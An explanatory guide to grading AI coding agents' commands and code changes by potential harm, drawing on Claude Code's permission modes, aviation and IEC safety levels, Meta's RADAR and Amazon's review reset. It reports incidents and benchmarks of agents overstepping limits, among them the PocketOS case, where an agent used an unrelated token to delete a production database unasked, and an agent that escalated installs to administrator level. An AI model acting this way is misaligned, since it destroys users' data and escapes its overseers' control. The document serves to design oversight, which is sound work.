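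Teams can add hard denials in plain English, such as "never empty or drop a table in the production database". They need to include the entry `"$defaults"` in the same list, or their rules will replace the built-in rule that protects against data leaks. A model interprets these rules, so Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the managed settings for an action that must never run.

Claude Code also separately checks for deletions of critical paths, which include the root of the disk, top-level folders such as `/etc`, the home folder, and the working folder and its parents. No allow rule can approve an `rm` or `rmdir` command that targets one of them. Manual mode prompts the developer, auto mode sends the command to the reviewing model, and `dontAsk` mode blocks it. Bypass mode also prompts the developer, although by December 2026 Anthropic had added a way to turn that prompt off.

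The check also finds a deletion inside another command. However, like a deny rule for `rm`, it does not cover a Python script that deletes the same folders.

### The loss of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

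The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single `curl` request containing the operation `volumeDelete`. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the volume, which held the production database, and Railway's backups of it.

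PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway disagree about how well Railway's tokens and backups were designed, but they agree on the request, the overly powerful token and the lack of delay before the deletion.

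Not all of the four questions would have helped equally:

| Question | Answer | Could a gate have known? |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst likely result? | The company loses its live data | Only by looking up the volume, because the request contained just an ID |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not through any option open to the customer | Yes, from Railway's documentation |
| How many people does it reach? | Every business that relied on PocketOS | Only by looking up the volume |
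| Did the user ask for it? | No | Yes, from the conversation |

A reviewer would have caught the deletion most easily by checking the command against the user's request. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the conversation and the command were enough to show that. Reversibility would have been the next best signal. A rule based on the command's family might well have missed the deletion, because `curl` is a network transfer and the address belonged to the team's own hosting provider, which many teams would list as a known destination.

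Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is unreliable evidence, but if this one is right, asking the agent to grade its own command would have produced far too low a tier.

The hosting company, Railway, could also have made the command less dangerous. It kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deleted them immediately when a program sent the request directly. A Railway employee had explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. A `volumeDelete` request is now much easier to undo, which lowers its tier without any change to the gate.

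The token also gave access to the whole account, although Crane had created it to manage web addresses. The request would have failed with a token limited to one project's staging environment. The shop should limit its tokens in the same way and keep a backup that the agent's account cannot delete.

### How often agents exceed the request

Some benchmarks measure how often agents do something similar on a smaller scale. *Overeager Coding Agents*, the study whose risk tiers appeared earlier, covers about 7,500 runs of 500 harmless tasks. In one example, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted that file.

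Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did more than they were asked in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the harness can matter more than the model. Claude Code ran without the model that reviews actions in auto mode, which might have blocked some of these actions.

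The researchers also found that removing the stated limits from requests raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% on 76 pairs of tasks for Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6. Two other models showed similar increases. But the researchers had picked these tasks by hand. On the full benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the difference with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. The rates are probably somewhat too high, since a human reviewer agreed with only 76% of a sample of the automatic findings of overreach.

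Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied the instructions more systematically. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and whether they described a contained system or a shared, live one, but the system itself stayed the same. Five combinations of agent and model then worked through all the versions with no approval prompts.

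The agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0 to 46.3% of runs. Counting only the runs in which they acted, the range was 55.8 to 67.8%. A vague target did the most damage:

| | Target named exactly | Target most vague |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Action on a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Action beyond the authorized scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

These percentages also count only runs in which the agent acted, and a run can appear in both of the last two rows.

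The possible harm barely affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. If agents do not become more careful as the possible harm grows, the gate has to be stricter with commands that could do more harm.

How often agents exceeded the scope, however, depended heavily on the type of system. They did so in at most 37.6% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build folder. The rate rose to 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. Ji and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a person involved in those tasks. They tested small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and simulated most of the large services, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents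 on real systems.

Much of this overreach does little harm. In up to 79% of runs on system tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created test or draft scripts that nobody had requested. A gate that stopped every such script would constantly interrupt the developer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark based on 44 real cases, describes an agent that adds a reaction to a pull request without permission, which exceeds the task but hurts nobody.

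Actions sorted by type of consequence still need to be checked against what the user wanted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses four types: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. In its test, people supervised an agent for a simulated day. The task required some of the agent's spending, sending and deleting, but other actions of the same types went beyond the task.

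### When a review is worth its cost

A team can estimate how much harm a command must be able to do before a review pays for itself:

`break-even harm = cost of a review / (share of commands that are harmful × share of those the reviewer catches)`

Suppose a review costs $1, a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour, and one command in 1,000 is harmful. Reviewing 1,000 commands then costs $1,000 and gives the reviewer one harmful command to catch. If the reviewer catches 89% of harmful commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's tester study, review is worth the cost when the average harm per harmful command exceeds $1,000 / 0.89, or about $1,120. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, as the human testers did, the average harm must exceed about $7,350.

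The share of harmful commands varies between families, and the break-even point varies with it:

| Harmful commands | Reviewer catches 89% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $112,000 | $735,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,120 | $7,350 |
| 1 in 50 | $56 | $368 |

The shares in the first column are invented, but the pattern holds for any plausible values. Reading ordinary project files probably belongs near the top row, where a bad command would rarely do enough damage to justify a review. Changes to the production database belong near the bottom, where it is worth paying a dollar for a review even if the reviewer is inattentive.

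A reviewing model costs much less than a developer's minute. If each review cost one cent, the break-even point with an 89% catch rate would fall to about $11. False blocks would then be the main expense. If the model wrongly stopped 2% of harmless commands and each false block wasted $5 of someone's time, the break-even point would rise to about $120. This still favours using a model to review most commands and a developer only for the high tier.

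After 50 or more prompts, the human testers' catch rate was 5%. At that rate, a $1 review is worth its cost only when the harm a command could do exceeds $20,000.

The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide when one loss could end the business. The shop might survive a thousand small mistakes but not the loss of every order. It should therefore refuse or review a command in the critical tier even when the formula slightly favors running it without review, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

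### When nobody knows the consequence

Grading commands by the harm they could do assumes that someone can foresee their effects. The request that deleted PocketOS's database contained an ID, but the ID did not show that the volume held live data.

The gate can often get the missing fact with a quick check, as Claude Code does with `git status`. A similar check could have shown which environments used the volume before it was deleted. If the gate cannot get the fact, it should grade the command at the worst plausible tier until the agent supplies it. Auto mode already does this with forced deletions whose target it cannot identify.

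A gate that treated every command as maximally dangerous would be impractical, because people don't want to approve every run of `npm test`. In a sandbox with no production password and no route to the production network, that command belongs in a lower tier, whatever the test scripts contain.

Some consequences will still be unexpected, such as when a colleague needs a deleted branch that everyone thought was abandoned. Backups and delayed deletion help in these cases because they work even when the gate has graded the command wrongly.

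### When small steps add up

A series of low-tier commands can do high-tier harm. Suppose the agent copies the shop's customer list into a temporary folder, compresses it, moves the file into the folder of public images and pushes the change to the live site. The first three commands affect only the developer's machine. The last looks like a routine image update, but it publishes the customer list.

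The gate can catch this if it grades each command in light of the earlier ones. Anthropic instructs auto mode's reviewing model to treat commands joined by `&&` as one action, and to judge a script by its contents if the agent wrote it earlier in the session. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the reviewing model also checks the second agent's full history when that agent finishes. That check can only add a warning, because the actions have already run.

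Grading again whenever the agent gains wider access also helps. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It began inside one project, moved to the whole system and then attempted operations that needed administrator rights, without checking its authorization at either step. A person noticed and stopped it after 12 minutes, but a later investigation found 107 unauthorized folders of add-on skills. A gate that graded the system-wide installation separately could have stopped the agent at that point, however harmless the earlier steps were.

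The hardest case is one in which no single step stands out. If the shop's agent deletes discontinued products one at a time but misidentifies which products are discontinued, the four-hundredth deletion looks no worse than the first. A limit on total deletions per session would catch this. For example, the harness could hold the twenty-first deletion for the developer to review, with a list of the twenty products already deleted.

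## Setting the evidence a code change needs by the harm it could do

When the online shop charges a card, it sends the card processor a key that identifies the payment. If the customer's connection drops and the shop repeats the request with the same key, the processor recognises the repeat and does not charge the card again. The double charge described earlier could come from an agent changing one line:

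```diff
- key = order.id
+ key = new_id()
```

Each request now carries a new key, so the processor treats a repeat as a second payment and charges the customer twice.

The agent makes this edit with the same commands it would use to correct a spelling mistake in the documentation, and it needs write access to both folders. Command rules and the sandbox therefore treat the two changes the same way.

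The team therefore needs to grade the change itself by the harm the code could do once it is live. The questions about severity, reversibility and reach that set a command's tier work equally well for a code change. The tier then determines how much evidence the team requires before accepting the change and how it releases the new version.

### Software levels in aviation

For decades, aviation regulators have required more evidence when a failure could do more harm. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes by severity and sets a lower acceptable probability for each more severe class. The severity also determines the software level under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells developers to meet every objective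 that applies to that level.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Every statement, every decision and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Every statement and every decision |
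| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only | No set share of the code, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | Nothing |

The probabilities apply to failures of the aircraft's systems. Testing cannot show that software meets the strictest of them, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it requires a more rigorous development process where a failure would be more severe.

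The last column follows *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which NASA published for the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178C keeps the same levels and coverage criteria.

A refund rule shows how the criteria differ. Suppose a shop should refund an order only if the customer has paid and returned the goods. The correct code is `if paid and returned: refund()`, but the agent writes `or` instead of `and`.

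| Coverage | Orders to test | Do the tests expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement | Paid and returned | No |
| Every decision, with both outcomes | Paid and returned; neither | No |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Paid and returned; paid only; returned only | Yes |

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions generally needs at least 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

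Hayhurst and colleagues stress that tests should come from the requirements and that coverage is a way to measure those tests. An agent that instead wrote its tests by running the faulty code and recording the results could reach full MC/DC with the wrong `or` still in place.

When developers change approved software, the FAA requires an analysis of what the change affects, and that analysis determines what they have to verify again. This is the same idea as safe test selection, applied to reviews and documents as well as tests.

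### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Overview slides from its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), describe four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. SIL 1 covers systems that reduce a risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and each further level multiplies both limits by ten.

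In the IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing prevented it. A safety function that reduces the risk 80-fold cuts this to about one every 800 years.

A software level in aviation starts from the severity of a failure, while a safety integrity level (SIL) starts from the gap between the present risk and a tolerable one, taking other protections into account. For example, if a shop's card processor already rejected the second of two identical charges within a minute, the shop's own code would have less risk to remove.

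By the same arithmetic, ordinary evidence reduces risk only modestly. A test suite that catches 80% of regressions cuts the number that reach customers by a factor of five. A reviewer who catches half of the rest brings the factor to ten, just short of SIL 1. The factor of ten assumes that the reviewer and the tests tend to miss different faults.

### Doubts about the levels

A higher level means that the developers worked more rigorously, but it is harder to establish whether the software also has fewer faults. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found an objective way to measure software quality through testing, and that this is partly why the industry relies on coverage. They justify MC/DC mainly by the kinds of error it can expose.

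Coverage also cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. The IEC's slides summarise a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery:

| Phase in which the main cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
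| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

More thorough code tests would have helped most with the 15% that arose in design and implementation, and perhaps with some of the later changes. The sample is small, and the study did not compare systems built to different levels, so it can't show whether the levels work. It does suggest that a strict level needs more than strict testing. Accordingly, IEC 61508 sets requirements for every phase, including specification and later changes.

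Cost is another objection. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. NASA nevertheless requires full MC/DC for its own safety-critical software.

The shop should require different kinds of evidence at higher tiers, as well as more tests, because extra tests can be based on the same misreading of the specification as the agent's code.

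### Risk scores for changes

Large software companies make too many changes to examine each one this way, so some use a model to estimate which are risky. Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident on the live service.

Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, reported how many severe incidents an early version would have intercepted if Meta had held back the changes with the highest scores:

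| Changes held back | Severe incidents intercepted | Compared with holding back changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times as many |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 times as many |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 times as many |

The score is useful, but 15.4% of the severe incidents came from the half of changes that the model rated safest. Later versions are probably better. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes a version built on a language model, and a 2026 Meta paper gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of incidents.

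The score has also replaced some code freezes. Companies have often blocked all changes during busy periods, which lowers the risk but stops everyone's work. Meta says the score helped it eliminate major freezes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar change at an unnamed large technology company that used to freeze its code during the holiday season.

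The shop should use the consequence tier to set the minimum evidence and let a high risk score add to it. In a study at Meta, Nagappan and Rigby define risk as the likelihood that a change will introduce a defect, which leaves out how much damage the defect would do. The new payment key might well get a low risk score because the edit is short and tidy.

### Required reviewers

A small team can get much of the benefit from a list of folders and the people who must approve changes to them. On GitHub, this list is a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

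```
*             @shop/developers
/docs/
/payments/    @shop/payments-team
/migrations/  @shop/database-team
/.github/     @shop/leads
```

If several lines match a file, the last one applies. `/docs/` has no owner, so documentation needs no particular reviewer. The first line covers any folder the team forgot to list. If this file is in the `.github` folder, the last line stops an agent from removing the payments team from the list without a lead's approval. The team also has to turn on the rule that requires approval from code owners, or GitHub will only request their reviews.

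### Staged release and rollback

Some faults will get past every test and reviewer. In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new version first serves a small share of customers, and the team extends it to more customers only if nothing goes wrong. A rollback returns everyone to the previous version.

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and the new payment key makes it charge twice for 2% of them. If the team notices after five hours, a full release will have charged 100 customers twice. If the new version handled only 5% of orders, it would have charged five customers twice.

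The drawback is that five complaints are easier to overlook than a hundred, so the shop shouldn't wait for complaints. An automatic check could compare the number of charges with the number of orders and stop the release as soon as they differ.

A rollback restores the code but does not refund anyone. It is even less help with a database migration that deletes a column, because the old code will look for data that no longer exists. Splitting such a migration across two releases is safer. The first release adds the new column and keeps the old one, so the team can still roll back. A later release deletes the old column once the new code has worked for a while.

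### Meta's rules for changes written by AI

Meta has published the most detailed account of how a company decides which AI-written changes can skip human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR, which applies different limits depending on where a change came from:

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify | Who or what reviews each change |
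|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | All, once Meta has approved the program | Nobody |
| A standard AI task on the approved list | Safest 50% by risk score | Reviewing model |
| Other AI sources | Safest 20% | Reviewing model |
| A person | Safest 5% by default | Reviewing model |

The approved AI tasks have a looser limit than people do because they are narrow, repeated jobs, such as removing unused code, and each must have a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals. A person's next change could be anything, and the shop's agent takes on varied work too, so it is closer to the last row.

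RADAR's reviewing model accepts a change only if it can place every part in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Some code, including code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, never qualifies, whatever its score. Meta also blocks AI tasks with "test" in their names to keep AI from altering the test infrastructure without human oversight. Approved AI changes wait a set time before taking effect, and a person can still reject them.

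RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and accepted 331,720 of them. Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

Most of that difference could come from selection, because RADAR handles the changes that already looked safest. In the 2024 model's figures, the safer half of changes caused severe incidents at less than a fifth of the rate of the riskier half, without any special treatment. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. The result still shows that a large company can accept hundreds of thousands of changes without human review and see few incidents from them.

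### Amazon's stricter rules for critical systems

Amazon's retail site had several outages in early March 2026. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The company then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that changes to these systems need additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. An internal memo quoted in NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* called this "controlled friction".

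*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools, and says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. After a separate incident at its cloud business, which press reports linked to the coding agent Kiro, Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review for access to production.

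A double-charging bug would cost a shop the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. A rule based on the system being changed is also easier to enforce than one based on the author. Adams and colleagues point out that people use AI in changes that count as human-written, which blurs the boundary between human and AI changes.

### When the full suite is worth running

The team also has to decide when a partial test run is enough. In the earlier example, 10% of changes contain a regression, the full suite catches 80% of regressions and a slice catches 30%. Assume the slice is part of the full suite, so the suite catches everything the slice does.

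Of the 970 changes in every 1,000 that pass the slice, the full suite then finds a regression in 50, or about 5.2%.

`break-even cost of a fault = cost of the run / chance that it finds a fault`

Suppose a full run costs $20, which is 20 minutes of a developer's waiting time at $60 an hour. The run is worth it on average if a regression would cost the shop more than $20 / 0.0515, or about $390.

The result depends heavily on how well the slice fits the change:

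| Share of regressions the slice catches | Chance that the full run finds one | Break-even cost of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, for a slice that covers the edited code well | 0.5% | $3,700 |
| 30% | 5.2% | $390 |
| 5%, for a slice from an unrelated module | 7.5% | $265 |

If a test selection tool were perfectly safe, the full test suite would find no faults beyond those found by the tests it selected, so running the full suite would not be justified however much harm a fault could do.

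The cost of the run matters just as much. If the developer does something else while the agent waits, the run might cost $1 in computer time, and the break-even point at 30% would fall to about $19. Flaky tests raise the break-even point. If 5% of full runs failed at random and each false alarm took an hour to investigate, it would rise from $390 to about $440.

The shop can compare these figures with rough estimates of harm. A broken link in the documentation might cost $5, so the full suite isn't worth running. If a fault in search would lose $500 of sales before anyone fixed it, the run is just worth its cost. If each double charge costs $60 to put right, the 100 in the full release cost $6,000, and a $20 run saves about $310 on average.

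A staged release would have limited the damage to five customers, or $300, which is below the break-even point. But this assumes that somebody notices the problem within five hours. If nobody noticed for two days, 48 customers would pay twice and the cost would be $2,880, so the payments module should have both the full run and the staged release.

After the full suite passes, 2.2% of changes still contain a regression. Each regression costs $6,000, so the expected loss is about $130 per change. A half-hour review costs $30, so it pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least 23% of the remaining regressions.

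### A combined policy for the shop

The table below combines the gate on commands and the gate on code changes. The agent works in the sandbox throughout and has no production password.

| | Documentation | Search | Payments | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible harm** | A confusing page | Lost sales until the team rolls back | Wrong charges, which a rollback does not refund | Permanent loss of orders |
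| **Tier** | Low | Medium | High | High; critical if it deletes data |
| **Permitted commands** | Read, edit and commit; ask before a push | The same, plus the full test suite | The same as for search, with no live payment keys | The same as for search, plus migrations on a test database; the developer approves the production run |
| **Required tests** | A check that the pages build and the links work | Every test the change could affect; the full suite before release | The full suite, tests written from the specification by someone other than the agent, and a trial payment on the processor's test server | The full suite, and a rehearsal of the migration and its reversal on a copy of the data |
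| **Reviewer** | Reviewing model | Reviewing model; a developer if the risk score is high | A developer who knows the payments module | The developer responsible for the database |
| **Release** | At once | 10% of visitors first | 5% of orders first, with an automatic comparison of charges and orders | In two steps, after a backup that the agent can't delete |

For payments, the tests should also meet MC/DC for the few decisions that move money. Applying MC/DC to the whole shop would cost far more than most faults could.

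The percentages and the choice of tests are starting points. For example, a shop with ten orders a day would learn little from a 5% stage and might do better to have someone check each payment by hand for the first day.

### Changes in the wrong tier

The folder a file is in is only a rough guide to the harm a change could do. The payments module also uses the search function `format_price`, so a change to that function should get the tier of the most critical code that depends on it. The tests that a selection tool picks can show which modules depend on the function. Changes to settings such as tax rates need the same care.

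Documentation can be in the wrong tier too. Amazon attributes one of its March outages to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If the shop's documentation folder contains instructions for restoring the database, those pages deserve a developer's review even though they contain no code.

The harness can assign the tier from the list of changed files. The agent should not do this, because it could miss the same connection again. The agent may ask for a higher tier, but only a person should be able to lower it. Any folder should count as high tier until someone grades it.

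### Large changes split into small ones

An agent could split a risky change into several that look harmless. One adds an unused function that creates new payment keys. Another moves the payment-sending code to a different folder. A third connects the two. A reviewer who reads any of these alone might see no danger.

The FAA warns that aircraft failures rated minor or major individually can have hazardous or catastrophic effects in combination, so it requires developers to assess them together. The shop can do the same by grouping all the changes from one request and giving each change the tier of the whole group. It should also run the full suite on the combined result before release, regardless of how each part was tested.

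Splitting a code change into smaller ones is usually a good habit because small changes are easier to review and reverse, so a rule against it would make matters worse. Daily limits are a better safeguard against large numbers of changes. Meta limits each standard AI task to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on the task's record.

### Review queues that grow with the agents' output

Agents can write changes faster than people can review them. At Meta, the typical code change more than doubled in size in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of that rise. Together, these increases suggest that each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within a day has fallen, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

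Tiers keep most changes out of the human review queue. Suppose the shop's agents produce 100 changes a week: 60 to documentation, 25 to search, 12 to payments and 3 to the database. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing only the payments and database changes takes 7.5 hours instead of the 50 needed to review everything, plus half an hour for each search change with a high risk score.

Teams may be tempted to relax the limits if the queue still grows. Meta did this by raising one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. But they give only one incident rate for all the changes RADAR reviewed, without separate rates for before and after the threshold was raised, so a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed.

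It is safer for the shop to limit how many payments changes can wait for review at once. When the queue is full, the agents work on something else. This slows them down, but a tired reviewer who approves 12 payments changes in an hour adds very little evidence about any of them.

Developers learn how the code works by reading each other's changes, so skipping human review also means they learn less. Adams and colleagues warn that the balance between speed and shared knowledge may shift as automation spreads. A developer could read a few of the accepted search changes each week to preserve some of that knowledge and check whether the reviewing model is missing anything.
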